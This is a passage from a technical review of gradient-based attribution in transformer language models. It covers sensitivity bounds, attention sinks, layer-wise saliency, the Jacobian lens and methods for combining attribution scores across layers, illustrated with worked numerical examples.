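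The number of paths from position i to position n through L layers is the binomial coefficient C(n − i + L − 1, L − 1). In a 24-layer model with 1,000 tokens, one path leads to the last position from its own token, 24 lead there from the token before it, and about 5 × 10⁴⁶ lead there from the first token. A backward pass sums over all the paths without computing each one separately.

More paths do not guarantee a larger gradient, because the attention weights can make most paths negligible. In a real model, each J is also a matrix with positive and negative entries, so the contributions of different paths can cancel.

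### Limits on sensitivity

In graph neural networks, which pass information along the links of a graph, over-squashing is a loss of sensitivity to distant nodes when too much information has to pass through a bottleneck. The last position in a language model is such a bottleneck. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes the token there, which is responsible for the prediction, as the one likely to be most affected by over-squashing.

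Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, derive an upper limit on the sensitivity of the last position to each input token. They replace every matrix in the path sum with a limit on its size:

‖∂y(n)/∂h(i, 0)‖ ≤ C Σ ᾱ(n, k_{L−1}) ··· ᾱ(k₂, k₁) ᾱ(k₁, i), with ᾱ(k, j) = α(k, j)/β + δ(k, j)

Here y(n) is the final hidden state after normalisation, and α(k, j) is the attention weight that position k gives to position j. The constant β stands for the normalisation before attention. The term δ(k, j) is 1 if k = j and 0 otherwise, and represents the residual stream. C covers the MLPs and the other normalisations.

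The limit depends on attention because every move between positions multiplies a path by an attention weight, and on position because earlier tokens have more paths. Each additional layer adds paths and a factor in C for its MLP. In the three-token example, C and β are both 1 and nothing cancels, so the limit for the first token equals its gradient, 0.74. In a real model, the limit can be far above the true value, so a high limit does not show that the output is sensitive to a token.

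Barbero and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5, a 2024 model, for the last digit of a string of ones ending in a zero. The model started to answer "one" when the string reached about 300 digits. It did much better when the zero came first and the question was about the first digit. This fits the idea that early tokens have more routes to the output, but the evidence is indirect because the test measured answers, not gradients.

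Hankemeier and Schilling (2026), in *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention*, object that this derivation treats the attention weights as independent of the input, which leaves out the queries and keys. For one head and an earlier token j, the full Jacobian of the head's output o(i) is

α(i, j) W_V + α(i, j) (v(j) − o(i)) q(i)ᵀ W_K / √d

where v(j) is the value vector, q(i) is the query, W_V and W_K are the matrices that produce values and keys, and d is the length of a key. The first term describes the change in what the head copies from token j. The second describes the change in how much attention token j gets, and the 2024 limit omits it.

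The omitted term, the change in attention weights, can be larger than the term that is kept. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two tokens with values 1 and −1, so its output is 0. A small change to the first token raises its value at a rate of 1 and its attention score at a rate of 4. If the attention weights are held fixed, the output rises at a rate of 0.5. The change in the weights adds 0.5 × (1 − 0) × 4 = 2, for a total of 2.5. The published inequality is therefore not guaranteed to hold for a real model.

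Barbero and colleagues acknowledge the simplification and say it makes the result easier to read without affecting its main lessons. This is reasonable for the role of position and attention, because both terms of the Jacobian contain α(i, j) and the possible paths stay the same. But the omitted term can change how much each path counts, and therefore which tokens rank highest. Chowdhury (2026) shows in *Lost in the Middle at Birth* that this term vanishes in a model with random initial weights, so the simplified analysis suits untrained models better than trained ones.

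### Very deep models

Under further assumptions, Barbero and colleagues prove that the output of an infinitely deep model depends only on the first token. They assume that every layer has the same matrix of attention weights A, that every position after the first attends to at least two positions, and that the constants are such that each layer multiplies the hidden states by ½(I + A).

Repeating the first layer of the three-token example in this way raises the first token's share of the last position's sensitivity from 5% after one layer to 17% after two and 90% after ten. The share grows because each layer passes some of the influence back to earlier positions, and influence that reaches position 1 stays there, since position 1 can attend only to itself.

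*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) shows that depth alone does not make influence collapse onto the first token. In its model, each layer takes a share of its output from attention and the rest from the residual stream. If the attention shares add up to a finite number over infinitely many layers, later tokens keep some influence. If the sum is infinite, as it is for any fixed positive share, only the first token has influence in the limit.

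Real models have a limited number of layers, and their measured gradients do not collapse in this way. In ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, Herasimchyk and colleagues found that sensitivity at the embeddings was spread widely over the text and was often higher at both ends than in the middle. Predictions that ignored the residual stream were off by 0.62 on average, on a scale where 1 means all the influence is at the wrong end of the text. Using attention shares measured in each model reduced the error to 0.09.

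Chowdhury found the same U shape in a 24-layer Qwen2 model before training. Early tokens have many paths to the output, and the last token has a direct route through the residual stream, while tokens in the middle have less of either advantage. The highest sensitivity was about 100 times the lowest before training and about 1,000 times after. A high gradient norm for a token at either end of a prompt may therefore partly reflect its position rather than its meaning.

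### Attention to the first token

Many attention heads in trained models give most of their weight to the first token, even when it is only a marker for the start of the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to this marker in a typical prompt.

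They argue that sinks keep the model from mixing its tokens too much. Their analysis extends the 2024 limit to several heads by adding up the heads' attention weights at each step:

‖∂h(n, L)/∂h(i, 0)‖ ≤ Cᴸ Σ ᾱ(n, k_{L−1}) ··· ᾱ(k₁, i), with ᾱ(k, j) = Σ α(k, j, head) + δ(k, j)/H

Here H is the number of heads, and C is now a constant for a single layer. If the heads send most of their attention to the first token, little weight is left for paths between other tokens, so a change to one word spreads less. In one head studied in Gemma 7B, the value vector at the first token was also very short, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream and effectively switches the head off. This extended limit also treats the attention weights as fixed, so the objection about queries and keys applies to it too.

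To test the idea, Barbero and colleagues changed "greatest" to "best" in a text about Shakespeare and tracked how far the change spread through Gemma 7B. It spread much more when they removed the opening marker. However, some of the extra spread could come from disrupting the model with input unlike its training data. When they trained small models with the marker always in first place, removing it raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

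Their account also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model gave the first token more than 0.8 of their attention on average, compared with 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model. In models of about 120 million parameters, sinks were almost absent after training on contexts of 128 tokens and much more common after training on longer contexts. The second comparison is the better test because the researchers varied the context length themselves and kept the total amount of training text the same.

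A head's output can also be sensitive to a sink that contributes little to it. Suppose the first token has an attention weight of 0.8 and a value of 0.01, while the other tokens share the remaining weight of 0.2 and each have a value of 1. The first token contributes only 0.008 to the head's output of 0.208, but the derivative of the output with respect to its value is 0.8. Its gradient norm can therefore be high, unless its hidden state has such a large norm that normalisation shrinks the gradient. Removing the token from the head's attention would raise the output from 0.208 to 1, because softmax would give its weight to the other tokens.

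## How measured attributions change from early to late layers

Studies of attribution across layers have measured how hidden states depend on the input, how the output depends on hidden states, and how the loss depends on each layer's weights. These quantities can rise and fall at different layers of the same model, so a trend in one is not evidence of a trend in the others.

### How BERT mixes its input

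Brunner and colleagues used a Jacobian-based measure and found that a BERT token's median contribution to its own hidden state fell from 30.6% after layer 1 to 10.7% after layer 12. The final figure is still about five times the 2% that each token would contribute under an equal split in a 50-token text, roughly the length of the test samples. In the first three layers, a position's own token was always the largest contributor. After layer 6, another token contributed more at 18% of positions, and this became more common with depth.

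As the share from the token at the same position fell with depth, more of the contribution from other tokens came from farther away. Immediate neighbours contributed much less in the late layers than in the early ones, while tokens more than ten positions away contributed more. This increase partly reflects the size of the distant group. For a token in the middle of a 50-token text, 29 tokens are more than ten positions away, so an even split would give them 58% of the total. Per token, the nearest neighbours contributed most at every depth. BERT's attention can reach any position in any layer, so Brunner and colleagues conclude that the model learned this preference for nearby words from its training data.

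The model changes how it encodes a word's identity as depth increases. Up to about layer 4, an untransformed hidden state was usually still closest to the embedding of its own token. This became steadily less common in later layers, although a trained linear transformation could still recover most words. A transformation trained on layer 1 recovered fewer than 70% of the words from layers 11 and 12. One trained on layer 12, the last layer, recovered 94% of the words there and an even higher share from most earlier layers.

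Attention weights can show trends across layers that have no effect on the output. Suppose three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3. A head that gives each token a weight of one third outputs 2, and so does a head with weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5. In general, when a text has more tokens than a head's value vectors have entries (64 in BERT), many sets of weights produce exactly the same output. Brunner and colleagues subtract the part of the weights that doesn't affect the output and call the remainder effective attention.

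An earlier study of BERT found that attention concentrates on the opening marker in early layers, the separator between sentences in middle layers, and full stops and commas in deep layers. The peak on the separator disappears in effective attention, which excludes the part of the attention weight that does not change a head's output.

### Reading scores from a middle layer

Hou and Castanon (2023), in *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, argue that attribution scores taken at the embeddings include too much of the model's early processing. Previous work had linked BERT's lower layers to word order, its middle layers to syntax and its final layers to the specific task. A gradient taken after layer 7 passes only through the layers above it, so it should reflect the model's decision more than the sentence's grammar.

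They trained RoBERTa, a 12-layer model similar to BERT, to classify texts. For each position, they computed input × gradient at the hidden state, with the predicted class's logit as the target, and set negative scores to zero. This procedure, called Grad-CAM, comes from image recognition.

The scores belong to hidden states, and Hou and Castanon needed scores for words. RoBERTa learned to fill in masked words before it learned to classify, and the output layer from that training turns a final hidden state into probabilities for every word in the vocabulary. They apply this layer to the hidden states after layer 7 (or any other layer) and keep the probabilities of the words that occur in the text. Each word's score is then a weighted sum over positions:

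score(word) = Σ p(word | position j) × score(position j)

For example, a text might have two positions that score 4 and 1. If the output layer gives "not" a probability of 0.7 at position 1 and 0.1 at position 2, "not" scores 0.7 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.9. If "good" has probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, it scores 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6. The full method can also restrict each position to its most probable words.

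Hou and Castanon tested the scores by revealing words in a masked text, or hiding words in a complete one, in order of importance and tracking the classifier's accuracy. If the scores are good, accuracy rises quickly as words are revealed and falls quickly as they are hidden. The table gives the accuracy averaged over these steps for SST-2, the film reviews used in the earlier experiments.

| Where the scores come from | Revealing (higher is better) | Hiding (lower is better) |
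|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.748 | 0.770 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.804 | 0.756 |
| Embeddings | 0.797 | 0.713 |
| Layer 5, decoded | 0.832 | 0.640 |
| Layer 6, decoded | 0.854 | 0.617 |
| Layer 7, decoded | 0.867 | 0.609 |
| Layer 8, decoded | 0.836 | 0.660 |

The best layers were in the middle of the network. On AG News, a set of news articles in four categories, these were layers 6, 8 and 9. Layer 6 scored 0.895 for revealing and 0.739 for hiding (where lower is better) on this dataset, compared with 0.853 and 0.804 at the embeddings. Integrated gradients did slightly better than layer 6 at revealing (0.897) and clearly better at hiding (0.661). The integrated-gradients scores for the film reviews came from a larger version of RoBERTa, so the table does not compare the methods on the same model for that dataset.

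These results support reading scores from a middle layer, but they do not isolate the effect of depth. The decoded scores differ from the embedding scores in both the layer and the decoding step, and either could have produced the improvement. Hou and Castanon also picked the best layers using the same tests they report. A user with a new task would have to find a suitable layer first.

A more basic limitation of the decoding step is that it identifies the words a hidden state resembles, which may not be the words that shaped it. Brunner and colleagues could recover 93% of words from BERT's last layer, even though the median word supplied only 10.7% of the sensitivity there. If the hidden state at "good" includes the negation from "not" but still resembles "good", decoding will credit "good". Tracing the score back through the Jacobian would also credit "not", but it would include the early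 layers that Hou and Castanon wanted to leave out. Decoding also gives one score to each distinct word, so two mentions of "Apple" would share a score even if only one mattered.

In another test, they listed the highest-scoring words for each class and counted how many appeared in more than one list. Their method produced much less overlap than the alternatives, which they take as a sign that it finds class-specific words. Low overlap makes an explanation easier to read, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness. "Not" can be decisive in both positive and negative reviews, and a faithful method should then rank it highly for both.

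### Gradients and distance in decoder models

BERT and RoBERTa read in both directions, but *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how sensitivity depends on distance in models that predict the next token. The paper studies hybrid models, which alternate layers of full attention with layers that need less compute and either see only a limited window or compress the past into a running state. Its aim was to find out how much useful information lies beyond a window of a given length.

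They measured the gradient norm at the embeddings, averaged over long documents:

G(d) = average of ‖∂S/∂h(T − d, 0)‖₂

Here T is the last position and d is the distance back from it. G(d) was computed in Llama-3.1-8B, a standard model with full attention, on the assumption that the distances at which text contains useful information depend mainly on the text. G(d) was still substantial between 512 and 2,048 tokens back, and beyond that it settled at a roughly constant level above zero.

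The constant level does not necessarily mean that distant tokens help prediction. A norm is never negative, so gradients that point in random directions and average to zero still have a positive average norm. Qiao and colleagues attribute the remainder to rounding errors, imperfect training and general cues about topic and style.

The profile is harder to interpret because its target, S, is the sum of the logits of all vocabulary entries, averaged over the last 20 positions. Srinivas and Fleuret's objection applies, because this sum mainly measures changes that the logits share, which don't affect the probabilities. If we subtracted the average row of the unembedding matrix from every row, the model would make the same predictions, but its logits would add up to zero for every text, so G(d) would be zero at every distance. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the shared part of the logits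 carries no training signal of its own. The profile may still resemble one for log-probabilities, since both depend on the same routes through the model, but the definition of G(d) does not guarantee it.

Other experiments in the same study give better evidence about the layers that bring in distant information. Qiao and colleagues hid one of eight numbers in a text of about 16,000 tokens and asked for it at the end. After each layer, they trained a simple classifier to identify the number from the hidden state at the last position. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. These are the results for an 18-layer hybrid with a window of 128 tokens, numbering the layers from 0:

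| Layer | Type of attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 128-token window | 12.6% |
| 7 | Full | 39.2% |
| 8 | 128-token window | 33.1% |
| 9 | Full | 76.6% |
| 10 | 128-token window | 61.5% |
| 11 | Full | 75.8% |
| 12 | 128-token window | 69.1% |
| 13 | Full | 85.0% |

Accuracy rose at every full-attention layer in this range and fell at every window layer. In a comparable model with full attention throughout, it rose from 16.5% to 95.3% over two middle layers, then declined to 74.9% by the last layer. The later layers may still hold the number, but in a form that a simple classifier reads less well.

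When Qiao and colleagues limited the full-attention layers to about 2,048 tokens, the hybrid models became much worse at predicting words that depend on distant text. Limiting the other layers to the same range made little difference. In such a model, the layer gradient for a distant token is likely to change most at the full-attention layers, because a layer with a 128-token window cannot move information directly between positions more than 127 tokens apart.

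### Maps over tokens and layers

Some studies map the attribution score of every token at several layers. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* includes such maps for Llama-3.1-70B, which was asked to classify a patient's diabetes risk as high or low. The scores are input × gradient, computed at the hidden states for the log-odds of "HIGH" against "LOW".

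In the first layer, the scores were scattered over the prompt, with high values at words such as "diabetes", "pregnancies" and "glucose" and at the number 148. By layer 29, the important positions and the strength of their scores had changed. In the last layer, the scores had almost disappeared.

The last layer would be empty for any prompt, because input × gradient after that layer is zero at every earlier position and practically zero at the final one. The map therefore gives no information about whether patient data mattered to the answer.

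The change at layer 29 is more informative but ambiguous. The model may have moved information from "glucose" to a neighbouring position, and a score that moved with it would still describe the influence of "glucose". Comparing two prompts at the same layer avoids this problem. Adding a sentence stating that false alarms and missed cases were equally costly left the overall pattern similar, but several tokens, including "148" and "diabetes", changed from supporting "HIGH" to supporting "LOW". These maps are illustrations, and the natural way to check them would be to delete the words.

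*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) attributes a different kind of influence and tests the result with interventions. The experiments add a vector representing a concept, such as bread, to the hidden states of Gemma3-27B after layer 37 of 62. The model is then asked whether it detects an injected thought. At the settings used in most experiments, it answered yes in about 39% of trials with an injection and never in trials without one.

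To find the layers that turn the injected vector into a "yes", the study breaks the model's activations into features, which are directions that often correspond to a recognisable concept. A feature A can carry the effect only if it responds to the injection and the output responds to it. The score therefore multiplies the two derivatives and averages them as the injection strength r increases from zero, in the same way as integrated gradients:

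score(A) = (1/ΔS) ∫ (∂S/∂A) (∂A/∂r) dr

ΔS is the total change in the target. Using only one of the derivatives can be misleading. A feature for baked goods might respond to the injection at a rate of 5 and affect the output at a rate of 0.01, for a product of 0.05. Another feature might respond at a rate of 0.5 and affect the output at a rate of 2, for a product of 1. The first derivative alone would rank the baked-goods feature ten times higher, but the other feature contributes twenty times as much to the change in the output.

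If the features cover everything that passes through the residual stream at one layer, their scores add up to 1, apart from the contribution of any activations the features fail to capture. Adding the scores for two successive layers would count the same effect twice, because it passes through both.

The study sums the scores by layer for each concept, separately for MLPs and attention. For MLPs, layer 45 scored high across concepts, and layer 38, directly after the injection, scored high for some. For attention, layers 39 and 61 scored highest. The maps show these sums by concept and layer, so they do not show which prompt tokens mattered. They start at layer 38 because a vector added after layer 37 cannot affect earlier layers.

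Interventions confirmed the result for MLPs. Replacing the output of the layer 45 MLP with its average from runs without an injection reduced the detection rate from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop for any layer. Doing the same to whole attention layers had almost no effect, even though attention at layers 39 and 61 had high scores. The study suggests that several attention layers may carry the same information, so the model can do without any one of them, or that detection may depend mostly on the MLPs.

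A simpler score produced an even sharper mismatch. It multiplies each feature's activation by the feature's direct effect on the logit difference between "Yes" and "No", excluding effects that pass through later layers. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1% when the 200 features with the most negative scores, which push towards "No", were returned to their values without an injection. Doing the same with the 200 features that pushed most strongly towards "Yes" changed almost nothing. Both groups had extreme scores, and only the interventions showed that the second group was irrelevant to the behaviour.

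### Large gradients in early layers

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) tests whether early layers matter more than late ones when their gradients are larger. It uses small models and measures gradients with respect to weights.

Weight gradients can behave very differently from token scores. If a layer computes y(i) = W x(i) at every position i, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is

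∂Loss/∂W = Σ δ(i) x(i)ᵀ, where δ(i) = ∂Loss/∂y(i)

If the input x is 1 at two positions and δ is 2 at one and −2 at the other, the terms cancel and the weight gradient is zero, even though the loss is sensitive to the layer's output at both positions. A large weight gradient means that changing the weights would change the loss quickly. Ye points out that it does not measure how much the layer currently contributes, but researchers often use it to decide which parts of a model they can remove.

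Ye trained transformers with four layers, numbered 0 to 3, to either reverse or sort a sequence of numbers. Each layer had four attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 20 components. Ye trained the models on sequences of three to seven numbers and tested them on sequences of eight to eleven. For each component, Ye computed the size of the weight gradient, adjusted for the number of weights. Ye then replaced the component's output with its average and measured how many fewer sequences the model got exactly right.

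The two rankings agreed fairly well for reversal, with an average rank correlation of 0.72 over nine training runs. For sorting, the average over ten runs was only 0.27, and individual runs ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. Replacing the outputs with zero instead of their averages gave similar correlations, 0.73 for reversal and 0.34 for sorting, so the choice of replacement does not explain the difference between the tasks.

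On the sorting task, the average gradient norm of the attention heads changed with depth. A head is overrated if it ranked at least six places higher by gradient than by the effect of removing it, and underrated if it ranked at least six places lower. Each layer has 40 heads across the ten runs.

| Layer | Gradient norm | Overrated heads | Underrated heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.139 | 10 | 6 |
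| 1 | 0.172 | 21 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.093 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.052 | 0 | 17 |

Gradients were largest in layer 1, where about half of the heads were overrated, and smallest in layer 3, where 17 of the 40 heads were underrated. Ye concludes that a component's position in the network affects the size of its gradient independently of its importance. But gradient norms also fell with depth in the reversal models, where gradients predicted the effects of removal fairly well, so falling norms alone cannot explain why gradients failed on sorting.

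Hidden-state length could contribute to the trend. Gradients through a normalisation shrink as hidden states grow, so later layers may have smaller gradients for reasons unrelated to the task. Ranking heads only against others in the same layer would remove this effect, but it would not correct errors within a layer.

The "overrated" heads mattered a great deal as a group. Removing one from a sorting model lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, whereas removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points, or 14 times as much. This ratio compares the joint effect with that of a single head, so it exaggerates how far the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects. The table contains 35 overrated heads over ten runs, or 3.5 per run. If the joint test removed all the overrated heads in each run, their separate effects would add up to about 11 points, and the joint effect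 would be about four times that.

The runs also varied widely. In one, accuracy fell from 73% to zero when Ye removed the heads together, although removing them one at a time did no harm on average. In another, removing a single head lowered accuracy by 9 points on average, and removing the heads together lowered it by only 14.

Ye hypothesizes that the early heads can replace one another. Each head would then have a large gradient because it takes part in the computation, even though removing it alone has little effect. In the two-cue example, by contrast, redundancy reduced both gradients to zero. Gradients can therefore understate the importance of redundant components, or overstate it relative to the effect of removing one component at a time. Ye suggests testing the hypothesis by tracking how the heads develop during training.

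On this account, the large gradients were partly accurate. In another comparison on sorting, removing the two most overrated components lowered accuracy by 25.4 points on average, compared with 13.9 for the two most underrated ones. In the reversal models, removing the overrated components lowered accuracy less, by 10.1 points compared with 36.4 for the underrated ones. Removing components one at a time is therefore an unreliable standard for judging gradients when components can replace each other, and this explains some of the disagreement between gradients and removals.

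The experiment shows that the layer with the largest gradients is not always the one whose parts matter most. It concerns weights in toy models, so it does not provide an error rate for token attribution in large language models.

In pretrained models, how the size of weight gradients varies across layers also depends on the text. In Li, Li and Zhou's study, Qwen2-1.5B's gradients varied sharply from layer to layer for answers without written reasoning, but were nearly even for answers with detailed reasoning. An early peak on one set of answers is therefore not a permanent property of a model. Even gradients also don't mean that all layers contribute equally to the output, and training gradients are small wherever the model already fits the answer well.

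Qiao and colleagues use weight gradients to study when a layer learns, a question that suits these gradients better. Over the first 4,000 training steps of hybrid models, they followed the attention heads that retrieve distant information. When the other layers had a 2,048-token window, the query weights of the main retrieval head received little gradient until about step 1,500. With smaller windows, the gradient arrived much earlier. This fits their hypothesis that a large window delays learning, because the model can already predict most tokens without looking further back.

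### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, uses derivatives to estimate which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to produce. It complements token attribution, which traces the output back to earlier tokens.

It builds on the logit lens, a method from 2020 that applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix directly to an earlier hidden state. The logit lens assumes that the state already has the form that the last layer expects. Brunner and colleagues' experiments with BERT show why this can fail, since the encoding of a word changes with depth. The Jacobian lens first converts the hidden state with an average Jacobian:

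J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final)/∂h(ℓ), over many texts and positions

readout = unembedding of J(ℓ) h(ℓ)

If J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, the result is the same as that of the logit lens.

The readouts from early layers are often noisy, with many unrelated words and fragments. Averaging over texts may be one reason. If a direction in the hidden state raises the logit of "basketball" at a rate of 1 in half the texts and lowers it at the same rate in the other half, the average is zero, even though the direction matters in all of them. A direction's effect has more opportunity to vary between texts when many layers lie between the hidden state and the output. Errors in the backward pass can also build up over those layers.

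The R-lens is a variant meant to reduce these errors by using the backward rules behind relevance patching. It holds the normalisation factor fixed, simplifies the derivative of the MLP's nonlinear function, and halves the gradient where a gated MLP multiplies two vectors. It does not change the backward pass through attention.

The R-lens's developers looked for concepts that a model needs but the prompt does not mention, such as "Mars" in a question about the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun. The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models, but it found more of these concepts in all the larger ones, and the gap grew with model size. In a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, "basketball" appeared at layer 4 with the R-lens and at layer 20 with the Jacobian lens.

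They also removed from the hidden states the directions that each lens associated with the missing concept. In almost every model, removing the R-lens directions reduced answer accuracy more. This test used only 30 questions, but the result makes it less likely that the early R-lens readouts are merely more pleasing to read. At least some of the noise in the original lens therefore comes from the method, and early layers contain usable information that the original lens misses.

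The original Jacobian lens was less successful in an independent experiment with GPT-2, which compared it with the logit lens by how highly each ranked the token that the model went on to predict. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. In early layers of the small model, the Jacobian lens typically ranked that token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it in the top 50.

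The experiment estimated the average Jacobian from 30 texts, and later from 150, whereas Anthropic had used about 1,000. The result hardly changed between 30 and 150 texts, so a shortage of data is probably not the main cause of the Jacobian lens's failure. However, GPT-2 is an unusually favourable case for the logit lens, and predicting the next token is a different task from finding an unstated intermediate concept. The failure is therefore good evidence against using the Jacobian lens to read next-token predictions from small GPT-2 models, but much weaker evidence about the larger models for which the R-lens tests found a benefit.

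## Combining scores from several layers

For a 1,000-token prompt and a 32-layer model, one backward pass produces 33,000 scores, one for each token at the embeddings and after each layer. A researcher who wants to report one score per token, or one each for the early, middle and late layers, has to choose among these scores or combine them.

### Five options

Let s(i, ℓ) be the score of position i after layer ℓ, where layer 0 is the embeddings and L is the last layer. The score can be a gradient norm, input × gradient or integrated gradients.

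| Option | Combined score for position i | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings only | s(i, 0) | How the output responds to the input token, through all routes |
| One layer | s(i, k) | How the output responds to whatever position i holds after layer k |
| Band average | (1/n) Σ s(i, ℓ), over the n layers in the band | The typical response to position i in the early, middle or late layers |
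| Sum of all layers | Σ s(i, ℓ), for ℓ from 0 to L | The response to position i, added up over depth |
| Rollout | The entry for the last position and token i in M(L) ··· M(2) M(1) | How much of the last position's final state comes from token i, if each matrix M(ℓ) correctly describes the mixing in its layer |

Only the first and last options trace the output back to the input tokens. The other three assign scores to positions, which can be read as token scores only if position i still represents token i in the upper layers. Band averages also require the layers in a band to have similar functions, and sums require scores from different layers to be on the same scale.

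The simplest single-layer score is input × gradient at a hidden state. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) uses it under the name layer gradient × activation, alongside integrated gradients at the same layer. Maps that combine several layers are also common. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) computes a map of attention links between pairs of tokens at each layer of BERT and merges the maps into one.

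### Raw averages and two corrections

In a raw average, layers with large scores count for more. If T(ℓ) is the total of all scores at layer ℓ, a token's share of the combined score is

Σ [T(ℓ) / ΣT] × (the token's share at layer ℓ), with the sum over layers

In the three-token example, the gradients add up to 4 at the embeddings, 2 after layer 1 and 1 after layer 2. The raw average therefore gives the embeddings four sevenths of the weight, though nothing about the tokens justifies weighting the layers this way. The tokens' resulting shares are 12%, 34.3% and 53.7%.

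In real models, a layer's weight in a raw average of gradient norms depends partly on the length of its hidden states, because normalisation makes gradients shrink as hidden states grow. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) reports that hidden states stay fairly short through the early and middle layers and grow sharply in about the last quarter. All else being equal, the average would then mostly reflect the earlier layers. *The Tell-Tale Norm* also reports longer hidden states when Qwen3 models are in thinking mode, especially in late layers, so raw gradient norms may not be comparable between modes either.

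One correction is to divide each score by its layer's total:

share(i, ℓ) = |s(i, ℓ)| / Σ |s(j, ℓ)|, with the sum over all positions j

Signed scores should be normalised using their absolute values. If two tokens score 5 and −4, dividing by their sum of 1 leaves them unchanged. Dividing their absolute values by the total of 9 gives 0.56 and 0.44, and the signs can be restored afterwards if needed. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) rescales its scores this way because the size of integrated gradients depends on the scale of the embeddings.

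The other correction multiplies the gradient norm by the length of the hidden state, ‖h(i, ℓ)‖ × ‖∂S/∂h(i, ℓ)‖. The plain gradient norm measures the effect of a step of the same absolute size at every layer, while the product measures the effect of a step of the same relative size, such as 1% of the vector's length.

Suppose that at an early layer, where hidden states have length 10, the gradient norm is 8 for token A and 2 for token B. At a late layer, where hidden states have length 100, it is 0.1 for A and 0.4 for B.

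| Method | Early layer (A, B) | Late layer (A, B) | Combined share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 8, 2 | 0.1, 0.4 | 77% |
| Multiplied by length | 80, 20 | 10, 40 | 60% |
| Divided by the layer's total | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 50% |

Multiplying by vector length removes the effect of vector size but still gives a layer less weight if the output is less sensitive to it. Dividing each layer's scores by their total gives every layer the same weight, even if its scores are almost all rounding error. After the last layer, for example, input × gradient is practically zero at every position, but dividing by the total would turn the tiny remainder at the last position into a share of 100%.

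Giving every layer equal weight is not always desirable. LayerCAM, a method for image networks, normalises its maps because those from early layers tend to have smaller values. Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) reject this in *SkipPLUS* for vision transformers, which treat image patches as tokens. They found the early maps noisy and want them to influence the result less.

Scores that include activations have the same scale problem. *LeGrad*, a 2025 method for vision transformers, averages gradients with respect to each layer's attention weights. Its developers applied the same averaging to Grad-CAM, which multiplies gradients by activations. This raised a measure of how well the map located objects only from 8.7 to 9.5, which they attribute to activation values having different ranges in different layers.

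### Equal averages favour recent positions

Even with each layer normalised, averaging changes which tokens look important. These are the shares from the three-token example:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 18.5% | 42.5% | 39% |
| After layer 1 | 5% | 35% | 60% |
| After layer 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Equal average | 7.8% | 25.8% | 66.3% |

Averaging the scores across layers ranks the last token first, although the output is most sensitive to the second token's embedding. It also cuts the first token's share by more than half. The averaging causes this shift because the last position's share has to reach 100% by the final layer. The model did not use the recent text more than the embedding scores indicate.

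Leaving out the final layer reduces the effect but does not remove it. The first two rows average 11.8%, 38.8% and 49.5%, so the last token still ranks first.

An equal average of the layers' scores partly measures how many layers information stays at a position. Suppose a model has 40 layers and all the relevant information is at one earlier token until the last position copies it. If the copying happens after layer 10, the average gives the earlier token about 25% and the last position about 75%. If it happens after layer 30, the shares are reversed. The answer may depend on the earlier token just as much in both cases.

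Averaging the scores separately over early, middle and late bands of layers keeps some of this information, since a drop from one band to the next can show roughly where in the network the output stops depending on a position. As with single-layer maps, comparing the same band across two prompts, with the tokens in the same positions, is safer than comparing different bands within one prompt.

### Layer integrated gradients

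Integrated gradients can start from any layer. The reference is then a set of hidden states instead of embeddings, and the path runs from the reference to the real hidden states. Completeness still holds at each layer.

Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, published in October, apply this to a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over many steps. Their method, Diffusion Layer Integrated Gradients (DLIG), runs the model twice at a given step, once with the prompt and once with the prompt masked. The tokens generated so far stay the same in both runs. If a and a′ are the hidden states from the two runs after layer ℓ, and F is the log-probability of the generated tokens or of a chosen answer, then

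DLIG(ℓ) = (a − a′) × (average of ∂F/∂a at a′ + α(a − a′), for α from 0 to 1)

The multiplication is entry by entry, and adding up the entries at a position gives that position's score. The scores of all positions then add up to

F(with the prompt) − F(with the prompt masked)

The layer does not appear in this difference, so the total is the same at every layer.

The three-token model illustrates how this affects sums. Tokens 1 and 2 are the prompt, token 3 is generated text, and all embeddings equal 1. Masking a token sets its embedding to 0. The target is 4 with the prompt and 1.56 with the prompt masked, a difference of 2.44.

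| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.74 | 1.70 | 0 | 2.44 |
| After layer 1 | 0.20 | 1.40 | 0.84 | 2.44 |
| After layer 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.44 | 2.44 |
| Sum | 0.94 | 3.10 | 3.28 | 7.32 |

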